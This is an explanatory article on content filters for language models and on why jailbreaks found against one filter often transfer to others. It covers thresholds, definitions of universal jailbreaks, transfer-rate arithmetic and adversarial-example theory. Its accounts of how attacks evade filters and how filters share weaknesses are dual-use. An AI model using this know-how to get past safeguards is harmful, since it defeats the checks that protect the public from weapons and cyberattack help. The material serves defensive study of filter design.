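# Transferable attack strategies against content filters for language models

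## What content filters are and how they decide

A content filter is a classifier, separate from the language model it protects, that blocks harmful requests or replies. Companies that host large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run filters because some users ask for help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons, and training a model to refuse does not always work. Determined users look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. A jailbreak found on one filter sometimes works on another that its finder never tried, which researchers call transfer.

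### Refusal training and filtering

A company that hosts a model can stop misuse at four points. Before release, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests. Once the model is in use, a filter can check each request before the model answers. A filter can also check the reply, either once it is complete or in pieces as the model produces it. Later, staff and automated systems can review the traffic for accounts with a pattern of risky requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes roughly this arrangement for a family of models released in July 2026. Anthropic's account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 lists classifiers alongside safety training, offline monitoring and controls on who gets access.

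In refusal training, developers adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it tends to decline harmful requests. A filter doesn't change those weights. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper presenting a new filter, similarly distinguishes alignment training, which modifies the weights, from moderation, which a separate model applies afterwards from outside.

A content filter and the model's safety training can fail separately. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters, defines a successful jailbreak as one in which the filter returns "allow" for the text it inspects and the model's reply is harmful. A user who has talked the model out of its training must still get the exchange past the filter, and a disguise that gets past the filter still fails if the model refuses.

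Some tests measure a single layer of defense, while others measure the whole system. The jailbreak test in the GPT-5.6 card, for example, runs on the model without its production filters, so OpenAI describes the result as a measure of one layer. For each filter, Wang and colleagues report both how often an attack gets past the filter and how often it gets a harmful answer out of the whole system. Refusal training explains part of the difference between these two rates.

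The two mechanisms are easy to confuse from the outside. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for software developers, explains that a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model both return the same "refusal" code, although a separate field can name the classifier responsible. Developers can have blocked requests sent automatically to a different Claude model, which may well answer them.

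### Kinds of filter

The oldest kind of filter is a list of keywords or character patterns. These rules take very little computation, and anyone can see why they fired. But they miss whatever their writer did not anticipate, and they flag a chemistry student as readily as a poisoner if both use a listed word.

Small text classifiers learn from thousands of texts that people have labeled safe or unsafe under some policy. Training finds the features that separate the two groups. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier is never given the policy itself. It can only infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, and the company has to retrain it if the policy changes. But these classifiers are fast and inexpensive to run. OpenAI's Moderation API, a screening service for developers, offers classifiers of this kind.

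A guard model is a language model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, to label text as safe or unsafe. Because it is built on a general language model, it can take a written policy as part of its input. Many guard models come with a fixed list of harm categories, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes whatever policy the developer supplies. A gaming forum could use it to look for posts about cheating, then change the rule without retraining the model. However, OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. A written policy can also be used before a classifier is trained. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses a list of permitted and forbidden content to guide the production of training examples.

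Several large developers publish guard models that anyone can download. The details below come from OpenAI's announcement, an NVIDIA model page, and two research papers that used guard models for comparison, *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) and *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026).

| Guard model | Developer | Underlying model | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | Safe or unsafe, across 14 hazard categories |
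| Qwen3Guard Gen | Alibaba | Qwen3 | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | Labels for requests and replies, at several levels of severity |
| Nemotron-family content-safety model | NVIDIA | Gemma 3 4B | Separate labels for request and reply, optionally with the categories violated |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | A conclusion under the developer's own policy, with the reasoning |

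(The B figures are billions of weights.) Alibaba's middle label lets a strict operator block "controversial" text and a lenient one let it through.

The remaining kind of filter, the probe, is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations rather than on text. Activations are the long list of numbers a model computes for every token (a word or a piece of one) as it processes a passage. They carry information about what the model is processing, including some that never shows in its output. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on software for running probes, notes that a probe can in principle stop a reply before the objectionable words appear, whereas a text classifier has to wait for them. A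 probe needs access to the internals of the model it guards, so a business that rents a model over the internet cannot add one, although it can still use a guard model.

### Scores and thresholds

Most of these filters produce a number first and a verdict second. For a linear probe, the simplest sort, the whole calculation fits on one line. Let x be the average of the activations over all the tokens in a text, w a list of learned weights of the same length, and b a learned constant:

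score = σ(w · x + b)

The dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products. The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. A guard model gets to a score by another road, since its output is a word, but the operator can use the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" in the same way. (An ordinary language model with instructions to act as a filter may return just a yes or no, and then there is nothing to adjust except the instructions.)

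The filter flags a text when its score exceeds a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 keeps every existing flag and adds the texts that score between 0.5 and 0.7, some harmful and some not. This can only raise the share of harmful exchanges caught and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless exchanges flagged. To improve both rates, the operator needs a score that better separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones, because changing the threshold cannot improve both.

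A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines the scores of individual tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts of around 900,000 tokens, mostly ordinary computer code. A probe that averaged over all tokens, as in the formula above, missed 99% of the attacks in these prompts, because one harmful passage barely changes the average. A probe built on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts, which makes it useless as a filter. Their better designs, which mostly look for a high-scoring stretch of text, missed a few percent of attacks and flagged one or two percent of harmless long prompts.

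Developers set a filter's threshold according to which mistakes they consider worse, and they do this in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, fixed the refusal rate in advance by setting thresholds so that a filter would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges. The Google DeepMind researchers weighted each type of error and searched for the threshold with the lowest weighted total. Each percentage point of false alarms counted 50 on ordinary traffic and 2 on harmless questions that resemble attacks, while each percentage point of missed attacks counted 5. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose to also block a wide margin of probably harmless cybersecurity requests.

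### Why most flags are wrong

The weighting is 50 against 5 because attacks are rare. An invented example shows how much this rarity matters.

When harmful exchanges are rare, even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those and flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only 8.7% of its flags are correct.

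In general, if p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Because p is so small, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false positive rate. Raising the filter's detection rate from 95% to 100% would increase that share from 8.7% to only 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would increase it to 49%.

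The example is fairly realistic. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecasts that about 86 in every million conversation turns with its largest GPT-5.6 model would break its harassment policy, before any filter acts. The forecast for forbidden sexual content is higher, at 0.07%, and at that rate about 40% of the same imaginary filter's flags would be correct. The share of correct flags therefore depends on how common the forbidden content is, as well as on the filter.

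A filter's false positive rate also depends on who is asking, because filters flag some kinds of harmless text far more often than others. When Kramár and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a filter against cyberattacks, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, such as requests to explain a famous past breach. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 7% of those questions, but it missed 16% of short attacks, compared with 9% for Flash. A false positive rate measured on general chat is therefore of little use to a security engineer, who regularly asks questions that resemble attacks.

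Anthropic's billing reflects the same unevenness. According to *Refusals and fallback*, a page of its developer documentation, customers pay for a request blocked before any output only in categories where the company measures few false positives. These categories include biology but not cybersecurity.

Operators can reduce the harm from so many wrong flags in two ways. First, they can respond to a flag with a second, more careful check or an answer from a less capable model. Either does less damage than a flat refusal, so operators can set a lower threshold. Second, they can look at more than one exchange. At a rate of 0.1%, a typical harmless user would see a flag once in a thousand exchanges, so ten flags in an afternoon are stronger evidence of misuse than one. According to an OpenAI help page, many recent risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology can trigger additional checks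 on every request from that account, whatever its subject. This method is less reliable for security engineers, whose harmless questions also accumulate flags.

### Cost, and what a filter has to go on

A filter has to check all or nearly all traffic to find the few harmful exchanges. Kramár and colleagues point out that using a second model as capable as the one it guards could double the cost of the service. It would also make users wait longer. Filters are therefore usually much smaller than the models they guard. Cunningham and colleagues guarded Claude Opus 4, then a top model, with filters built from Claude Haiku, the smallest model in the Claude range.

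Many systems save more compute by filtering in stages. A small filter with a low threshold checks everything, and a larger one checks only what the first flags. In one of the Anthropic systems, the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic, so the two together used about 43% of the compute needed to run the larger filter on everything. OpenAI does the same for biology and self-harm, using small classifiers to pick out the relevant conversations and a slower reasoning model to judge them. Even so, OpenAI says that safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computing in some recent launches.

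Probes are even cheaper to run, because they reuse activations that the guarded model has already computed. The probe that Google DeepMind researchers selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. They got their best results by relying on the probe's score when it was very high or very low and sending the remaining 8% or so of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

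Small size limits what a filter can work out from a text, and a text filter of any size can use only the text it receives. The four guard models in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* classified raw text without access to any other model's activations, as is normal. A filter on requests runs before the reply exists, so it cannot take the reply into account. A filter that receives only the reply does not have the request, and a reply can be hard to judge without it. Some newer systems use an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the request that produced it. Others give the filter the whole conversation, which takes more computation.

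Whether a request is harmful can depend on facts that appear in none of these. Testing a company's network for weaknesses is a routine paid service if the company ordered it and a crime otherwise, yet the request can be worded identically. Anthropic writes that the difference in such work lies in who is doing it and under what authorisation. For Fable 5, it expects to block most such requests until it can better restrict access to people it knows to be legitimate.

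## What it means for an attack to transfer

An attack on a content filter transfers if it works on filters other than the one the attacker found it on. This is different from working for many requests in one domain, such as biological weapons, or working in several domains. These three kinds of breadth are easy to confuse, partly because the word "universal" sounds as if it covers them all.

### Universal jailbreaks

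In jailbreak research, a "universal" attack is one that works across many requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of requests in one domain and obtains detailed, specific answers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's tests of leading companies' models, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe, as opposed to a single toxic reply.

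Whether a jailbreak works across many requests matters most for attackers who are not experts. A novice trying to make a weapon needs help at many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Suppose a process has ten independent steps, each requiring a detailed answer. A jailbreak that obtains such an answer 60% of the time gets the novice through all ten steps only 0.6% of the time. At 95% per step, the novice gets through all ten 60% of the time.

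FAR.AI, an organization that tests AI safeguards, calls a jailbreak universal for a given model if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Each domain has 72 requests.

Under both definitions, a jailbreak can be universal within a single domain, but they differ in how much of that domain it has to cover. Anthropic's tests have been stricter than its wording. Cunningham and colleagues paraphrase "the vast majority" as "a majority", but they called a jailbreak "universal" only if it got answers to all eight of their test questions. They called one that got six or seven answers a "high-risk vulnerability". FAR.AI would count that jailbreak as universal, because six out of eight meets its 75% cutoff.

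FAR.AI's standard for detail is probably stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic counts an answer if it scores at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer. FAR.AI requires half the harmful details on a list compiled from several unguarded answers, and a single answer is unlikely to contain the whole list.

OpenAI applies the word to an exact prompt. In a 2025 contest for GPT-5, it offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its questions about biological and chemical risks, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that got the model to answer five questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation, so getting past the filters is part of the definition. The top reward has since doubled to $50,000, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026).

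Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behavior, from universal ones, which unlock "an entire class of harmful behaviors". Anthropic has also begun to treat breadth as a matter of degree, with a draft severity scale that scores a technique partly by how many distinct offensive tasks it works on.

None of these definitions involves a second filter. A jailbreak that gets one company's system to answer every biology question may fail completely on another company's system. A rewording of a single request might get past every filter on the market but not work for any other request.

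Breadth across domains is harder to separate from transfer. FAR.AI counts how many of its five domains each universal jailbreak works in, but some companies use different filters for different subjects. Anthropic, for instance, says that separate classifiers block some of the topics its cybersecurity classifiers leave out. A jailbreak that works in two domains may therefore have passed two filters, and an outside tester usually can't tell whether it has.

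### Texts, strategies and procedures

An attack can transfer as an instance, a strategy or a procedure. An instance is one exact text that gets past the filter. A strategy is the general idea that many such texts share. A procedure is the way someone found the text, for example with a program that keeps revising a prompt until it gets past the target.

Exact texts are the easiest attacks to test on a second filter and the easiest for a company to block. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million attacks. They adapted most of the building blocks instead of copying them, because providers patch texts that circulate widely. They write that "what transfers is the underlying mechanism", once someone has put it into a new form.

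When a known text that gets past filter A fails on filter B, the strategy behind it may still work, because B's developers may have seen that text before. To test the strategy, a researcher has to try several new texts that use it. A strategy described loosely enough, such as "disguise the request", will transfer to every filter. A claim that a strategy transfers is therefore only informative if it identifies what the strategy exploits, such as an assumption that both filters make about the text they receive.

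A procedure transfers in a weaker sense than an exact text does. In a static attack, the attacker fixes the text in advance, while in an adaptive one they revise it in response to the target's behavior. An adaptive procedure may succeed against both A and B with two texts that have nothing in common. The attacker also has to repeat the search for each new target, whereas an exact text that transfers takes only one message to the second target. FAR.AI left adaptive methods out of its test because running them across its full set of attacks and requests would have cost too much.

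Researchers can easily mistake a search procedure that works against two defenses for a single prompt that passes both. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied seven safeguards placed around one model. They point out that when a researcher runs a fresh search against each of two defenses and the same harmful requests get through both, there may still be no single prompt that passes both. Writing a prompt to read naturally helps it pass a filter for odd-looking text, but doesn't help against a filter that judges meaning. They acknowledge that an earlier version of their own work made this mistake.

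Neither kind of result predicts how well an attacker will do against several defenses running together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of their safeguards as one system, 57% of attempts succeeded, more than the 47% implied by their results for each safeguard separately.

### The transfer rate

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, who study models rather than filters, call a jailbreak transferable if success on the source model implies success on the target. That definition is all or nothing. For a collection of attacks, a rate is more useful:

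transfer rate from A to B = attacks that pass both A and B / attacks that pass A

In an invented example, a researcher tries the same 100 attacks on filters A and B. Forty pass A, 30 pass B and 24 pass both.

| | Pass B | Blocked by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass A | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Blocked by A | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The transfer rate from A to B is 24 out of 40, or 60%. That rate means little unless it is compared with B's overall miss rate, which is 30%. If the two filters' mistakes were independent, about 12 of the 40 attacks that passed A would also pass B, half the actual number. Of the 60 attacks that A blocked, only 10% passed B, so knowing whether an attack passed A helps predict whether it will pass B.

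The transfer rate depends on direction. From B to A it is 24 out of 30, or 80%, while A's miss rate is 40%. Dividing the transfer rate by the target filter's miss rate gives 2 in both directions. The two ratios are always equal, because each is the share of attacks that pass both filters divided by the product of the shares that pass each one.

The miss rate has to come from the same set of attempts as the transfer rate. If B misses only 2% of plainly worded harmful requests, comparing that figure with the 60% transfer rate would suggest an enormous overlap between the filters, even though most of the gap would come from the disguises. A small sample also makes the transfer rate less certain. With only 40 attacks that passed A, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%.

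Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula that connects all this to the decision to run two filters together. If p and q are the miss rates of A and B on the same inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that pass both = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

In the example, ρ is about 0.53, and adding B behind A cuts the share of attacks that get through from 40% to 24%. An operator who assumed uncorrelated mistakes and multiplied the two miss rates would expect 12%.

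*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested various filters on 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as filters each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their mistakes had been unrelated, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The transfer rate between them was therefore about 50%, nearly five times the base rate.

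A set of fixed text-matching rules gave a very different result. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the language models, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. About 9% of the actions that passed the rules also passed the model, slightly less than the model's ordinary miss rate. Nobody revised the actions to beat a filter, so these figures describe how mistakes overlap on ordinary cases. An attacker could look for the cases that both filters miss.

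### When an attack has succeeded

To succeed, an attack must pass the filter on requests, get the model to comply, and produce a useful answer that passes any filter on replies. One filter that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, which looked for unusual text, blocked none of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. Only 7% of those requests obtained a harmful answer, because the small model behind the filter, Vicuna-7B, refused most of them.

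Usefulness can be the hardest condition to meet. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic gave a sample of prompts written by paid attackers to a model with no filter and no safety training. The model gave sufficiently detailed harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to disguise them. Safety training reduced the figure to 14%, a filter on requests to 2%, and filters on both requests and replies to 0.5%. A disguise can also make the model's answers worse without changing the question's meaning, an effect known as capability loss.

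Judging whether an answer is useful introduces errors. Timm and colleagues use three automated graders: one for whether the reply complies, one for whether it addresses the original request, and one for how much harmful detail it contains. A reply succeeds only if it passes all three, so working instructions for a different crime do not count. When staff checked 600 replies by hand, the graders had counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. Success rates from this method are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although nobody checked whether the instructions were correct.

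The same prompt may also fail on one try and succeed on the next. Angell and colleagues sample ten replies to each prompt, using the average score to measure a jailbreak's strength and the best score to decide whether it succeeded. The best score is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying, although each retry gives the operator another chance to notice the account.

These further conditions can make a transfer rate misleading. Suppose that in the invented example the model behind B answers 12 of the 24 attacks that passed both filters, and that 6 of those answers are useful. The transfer rate is still 60%, but only 15% of the attacks that passed A get a useful answer from B. An attack that works at one company and fails at another may have been blocked by a better filter, or it may have passed the filter and been refused by a model with better refusal training. To tell these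 cases apart, a researcher can put the same model behind both filters, or report filter passes and harmful answers separately, as Wang and colleagues do.

### Hard cases

If filter B lets through 95 of every 100 attempts, the transfer rate to B will usually be high, whichever filter the attacks came from. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show this problem. They took prompts that an automated search had tailored to each safeguard and tried them on all the others. With no safeguard at all, the full set of prompts succeeded about 74% of the time. Excluding the guard model, the prompts succeeded 72% of the time on the safeguard they were made for and 70% of the time on the rest, but these similar rates may reflect weak safeguards rather than transfer.

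Most of the safeguards in that test blocked almost nothing. Two of the seven blocked none of the 800 prompts and two others blocked 7 and 30, while the guard model blocked 786. The attacks transferred in the literal sense that they worked on defenses they weren't designed for, but this is not evidence that the defenses share a weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in every such comparison, which would make it obvious when a safeguard has little effect.

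An attack that still works after a model update is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what the company changed. If the company replaced only the guarded model, the filter is the same, and the attack's continued success is evidence about the new model. If the company retrained the filter, the attack has transferred from the old version to the new one. This would be weaker evidence of transferability than success against two companies' filters, since successive versions probably share much of their training data.

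Outsiders often cannot tell which of these happened. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 but not in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. Readers cannot tell from these counts whether any particular jailbreak survived, or which layer stopped the ones that failed. Anthropic's June 2026 change to Fable 5 is easier to interpret, because the company kept the model and trained a new classifier. It reports that the classifier blocks one previously successful technique in over 99% of cases.

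Some attacks overcome a model's refusals without encountering a filter. In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 had bypassed only the model's conversational refusals, not its core safeguards. Requests can also fall outside a filter's scope. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, are not meant to cover cheating in video games. If they allow a request for help with cheating, they are working as intended, and the attacker has learned nothing about how to get past them.

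Counting requests that neither filter was meant to block can make attacks seem to transfer when they don't. Suppose two filters make unrelated mistakes. Of 100 attacks, 40 pass filter A, 30 pass filter B and 12 pass both, so the transfer rate from A to B (12 of 40) and B's miss rate (30 of 100) are both 30%. Adding 20 requests on a subject that neither filter covers, all of which pass both, raises the transfer rate to 53% but B's apparent miss rate to only 42%. The filters now seem to share a weakness, but the increase comes entirely from requests their operators never asked them to block.

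## Why different filters share weaknesses

In Yang's test, two language models acting as filters missed the same harmful actions nearly five times as often as they would by chance. Shared weaknesses like this have five plausible explanations, which lead to different predictions about where attacks will transfer.

| Explanation | Attacks should transfer most between | Transfer should fall when |
|---|---|---|
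| Overlapping training data and benchmarks | Filters trained and tested on similar examples, whatever model they are built on | Developers collect their own examples |
| Common base model | Guard models fine-tuned from the same language model | Developers start from different models |
| Similar internal representations | Filters that organize text in similar ways, even if unrelated companies built them | The filters' internals differ |
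| Limited understanding | Any filters that cannot follow what the guarded model can | Filters become more capable |
| An unclear line between harmful and harmless | All filters, on cases that people also disagree about | Operators write more precise policies |

The explanations overlap. Guard models that share a base model will usually have similar internals, and companies that train their own base models still use much of the same internet text. But a company choosing a second filter needs to know which explanation matters most. If the cause is shared training data, the company should look for a developer that collected its own examples. If the cause is a shared base model, it should avoid pairing ShieldGemma with NVIDIA's filter, since both come from Google's Gemma family. If filters understand too little, neither choice will help much, and the company needs a more capable filter.

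### The discovery in image classifiers

Years before chatbots had content filters, researchers found that attacks on one image classifier can also work on others. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) studied adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Many of the images made to fool one network also fooled networks with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on a completely separate set of images. The mistakes therefore couldn't all result from chance features of one network's training.

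*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers, which score an input with a weighted sum, as a linear probe does. Two linear classifiers that learn the same task from different examples end up with similar weights, so a change that fools one tends to fool the other. In the paper's test on one deep network and two shallow ones, this idea explained a significant share of their common mistakes, but not all. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) later proved part of the idea, showing that linear classifiers trained on independent samples of the same data share weaknesses with high probability.

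*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how much two classifiers' weaknesses overlap. For a typical image of a handwritten digit, about 44 independent directions were found in which a small change fooled one network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, a design specialized for images, where about 15 directions fooled the first network and only 2 fooled both.

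Their explanation was that the two networks draw the boundary between one digit and another in nearly the same place. In one experiment, a change of size 1.64 was enough on average to cross the first network's boundary, and a further 0.32 crossed the second's. Training the second network on adversarial examples widened this gap to only 0.63. The attacks used changes of size 5, so they easily crossed both boundaries.

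However, Tramèr and colleagues also built a version of the digit task in which attacks did not transfer between a linear classifier and one with a curved boundary. Two classifiers can therefore both be easy to fool but vulnerable to different attacks.

The best evidence for the training-data explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that images contain patterns that help predict the right label but that people cannot see and attackers can easily change. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and so will any other classifier that learns from similar data.

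To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a classifier would mistake, say, a dog for a cat, then labelled each image with the mistaken answer. To a person, every label looked wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified 44% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images correctly, where guessing among the ten categories would score 10%. It could only have learned this from patterns people can't see. They then trained five types of network on the mislabelled images. Attacks transferred most often to the types that learned the most from those images.

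A content filter could learn fragile patterns of this kind from text. If most jailbreaks in a public collection share a phrase, a filter can score well by looking for that phrase, and filters from different developers who train on the collection may all learn the same shortcut. A shared benchmark would then hide the problem, because each filter would do well on it. But Ilyas and colleagues used images in their experiments, and they acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes.

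### Two linear filters

A short calculation shows how far an attack transfers between linear filters. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives a general version. Suppose filters A and B read the same list of numbers x, and each computes a total, w · x + b, like the linear probe described earlier. A higher total means the text looks more harmful. The weight lists w<sub>A</sub> and w<sub>B</sub> are vectors, or arrows in a space with many dimensions. Let both have length L, with an angle θ between them.

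An attacker who knows only filter A wants the change to x, of some small size ε, that lowers A's total the most. The best change points in exactly the opposite direction to A's weights:

δ = −ε w<sub>A</sub> / L

The effect on each filter is then

change in A's total = w<sub>A</sub> · δ = −εL

change in B's total = w<sub>B</sub> · δ = −εL cos θ

The attack therefore moves B by cos θ times as much as it moves A. B moves just as far as A if the weights point the same way (cos θ = 1), and doesn't move if they are at right angles (cos θ = 0).

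Suppose both filters give a text a total of 1 and flag anything above 0, and the attack lowers A's total by 2, to −1. If cos θ is 0.9, B's total falls by 1.8, to −0.8, and the text passes both filters. If cos θ is 0.05, B's total falls by 0.1, to 0.9, and B still flags the text. To lower B's total by 2 as well, the attacker would need a change 20 times as large, compared with 1.1 times when cos θ is 0.9.

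When the two weight vectors differ in length, the ratio is cos θ multiplied by B's length over A's. A filter whose score changes slowly with its input is therefore harder to attack, whichever filter the attack came from. Demontis and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear classifiers by replacing the weights with gradients, which measure how fast the classifier's error changes with each input number. They found that the angle between gradients helped to predict transfer in handwritten digit recognition and in Android malware detection, where real attackers try to evade the classifier.

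The calculation assumes small changes, because a curved classifier is almost straight only over a short distance. Rewriting a request in plain language breaks this assumption, because replacing even one word can move a filter's internal numbers a long way, and a strategy may replace every word. Different texts that use the same strategy also move those numbers in different directions, so there is no single δ to copy from one filter to another. Guard models built on different base models do not share a list x, so the angle between their weights is undefined.

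### Same words, different internals

Text attacks can transfer even between models with very different internals. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains this with two hypothetical networks that always give the same output but store information differently. Any change to the input affects both networks' outputs identically, but a change made directly to one network's activations will usually do something unrelated in the other, because the same activations represent different information there.

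If the second network's arrangement is a random rotation of the first's, the effect of such an attack is again multiplied by the cosine of an angle. The average size of that cosine is about √(2/πH), where H is the number of values in the activations. For H = 3,000, it is about 0.015, and the attack is as likely to push the second network the wrong way as the right way.

Experiments gave the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks that changed the images worked almost as well on other classifiers as on the ones they were made for, while attacks on the internal layers mostly failed to transfer. In language models, attacks on the internals rarely worked on independently developed models, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model, most of which had received further fine-tuning. The activations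 of those versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. (These figures compare activations, not the weights of two filters, so they only illustrate the two cases above.)

A common base model therefore matters a lot when an attack depends on a model's internals, but it seems to matter less for text attacks. When Gupta and colleagues tried text attacks on a group of models that can also read images, a single attack could succeed 100% of the time on one new model and never on another. They found some sign that attacks transferred better between models built on the same language model, but attacks could transfer without a shared language model.

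### Jailbreak strength and model similarity

In a 2025 study, Angell and colleagues tested the representation explanation on a large scale, using 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 500 million to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and used ten replies from every model to score each prompt's strength and success.

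To measure the similarity of two models, they used 10,000 harmless prompts, so that the result would not depend on how either model refuses. For each prompt, they recorded the activations about four-fifths of the way through the model's layers and found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Two models are similar if they put the same prompts close together:

similarity = neighbor pairs found in both models / neighbor pairs found in either model

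If each prompt's two lists of 100 neighbors share 50, the similarity is 50 out of 150, or 0.33. Unrelated lists would share only about one neighbor, for a similarity of 0.005. Every pair of models in the study scored far higher than that, although few scored above 0.5.

Angell and colleagues then checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Their score is the probability that a jailbreak that worked on the second model was stronger on the first than a jailbreak that failed on the second. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Every pair of highly similar models had a high score, but so did some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for strength on one model to predict success on another. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six models were that large,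 giving 15 pairs.

A high score means that jailbreaks that were stronger on the first model were more likely to work on the second, even if few did. The correlation also doesn't show which explanation is right, because models with similar representations often come from the same family and share much of their training data.

The study tested models' refusal training, not filters. Angell and colleagues concluded that the weakness lies in how models represent text, and they recommended external classifiers because a company can inspect and upgrade them separately. But a guard model is also a fine-tuned language model. If its base model represents text much as the guarded model does, the two could share some weaknesses.

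### When attacks did not transfer

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) found almost no transfer between four guard models that check images together with text. Images altered to attack one guard model succeeded 76% to 86% of the time on that model, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the other three. The guard models flagged at most 0.4% of the unaltered images, so a little of the effect may have transferred.

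Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the guard models' vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for the rest of the model. Each guard model had its own encoder, and the attack relied on the details of one. This fits the finding by Gupta and colleagues that image attacks on such models behave like attacks on internals. Shared training data does not seem to be enough for this sort of attack to transfer. Two of the four guard models, LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, come from the same source and probably learned from many of the same examples, yet attacks barely transferred between them.

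The result is weaker evidence about jailbreaks. The attack made safe images look unsafe so that the filter would block ordinary users. A jailbreak has to make harmful content look safe, and the two kinds of mistake may not transfer equally well. The researchers also didn't want the attack to transfer. In their scenario, a company sabotages a competitor's service and would prefer that the images not affect its own filter. Most importantly, the attack made tiny changes to images, while a jailbreak written in ordinary language doesn't depend on a vision encoder.

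### Mistakes without an attacker

Language models also often make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice tests. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard with more answer choices, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

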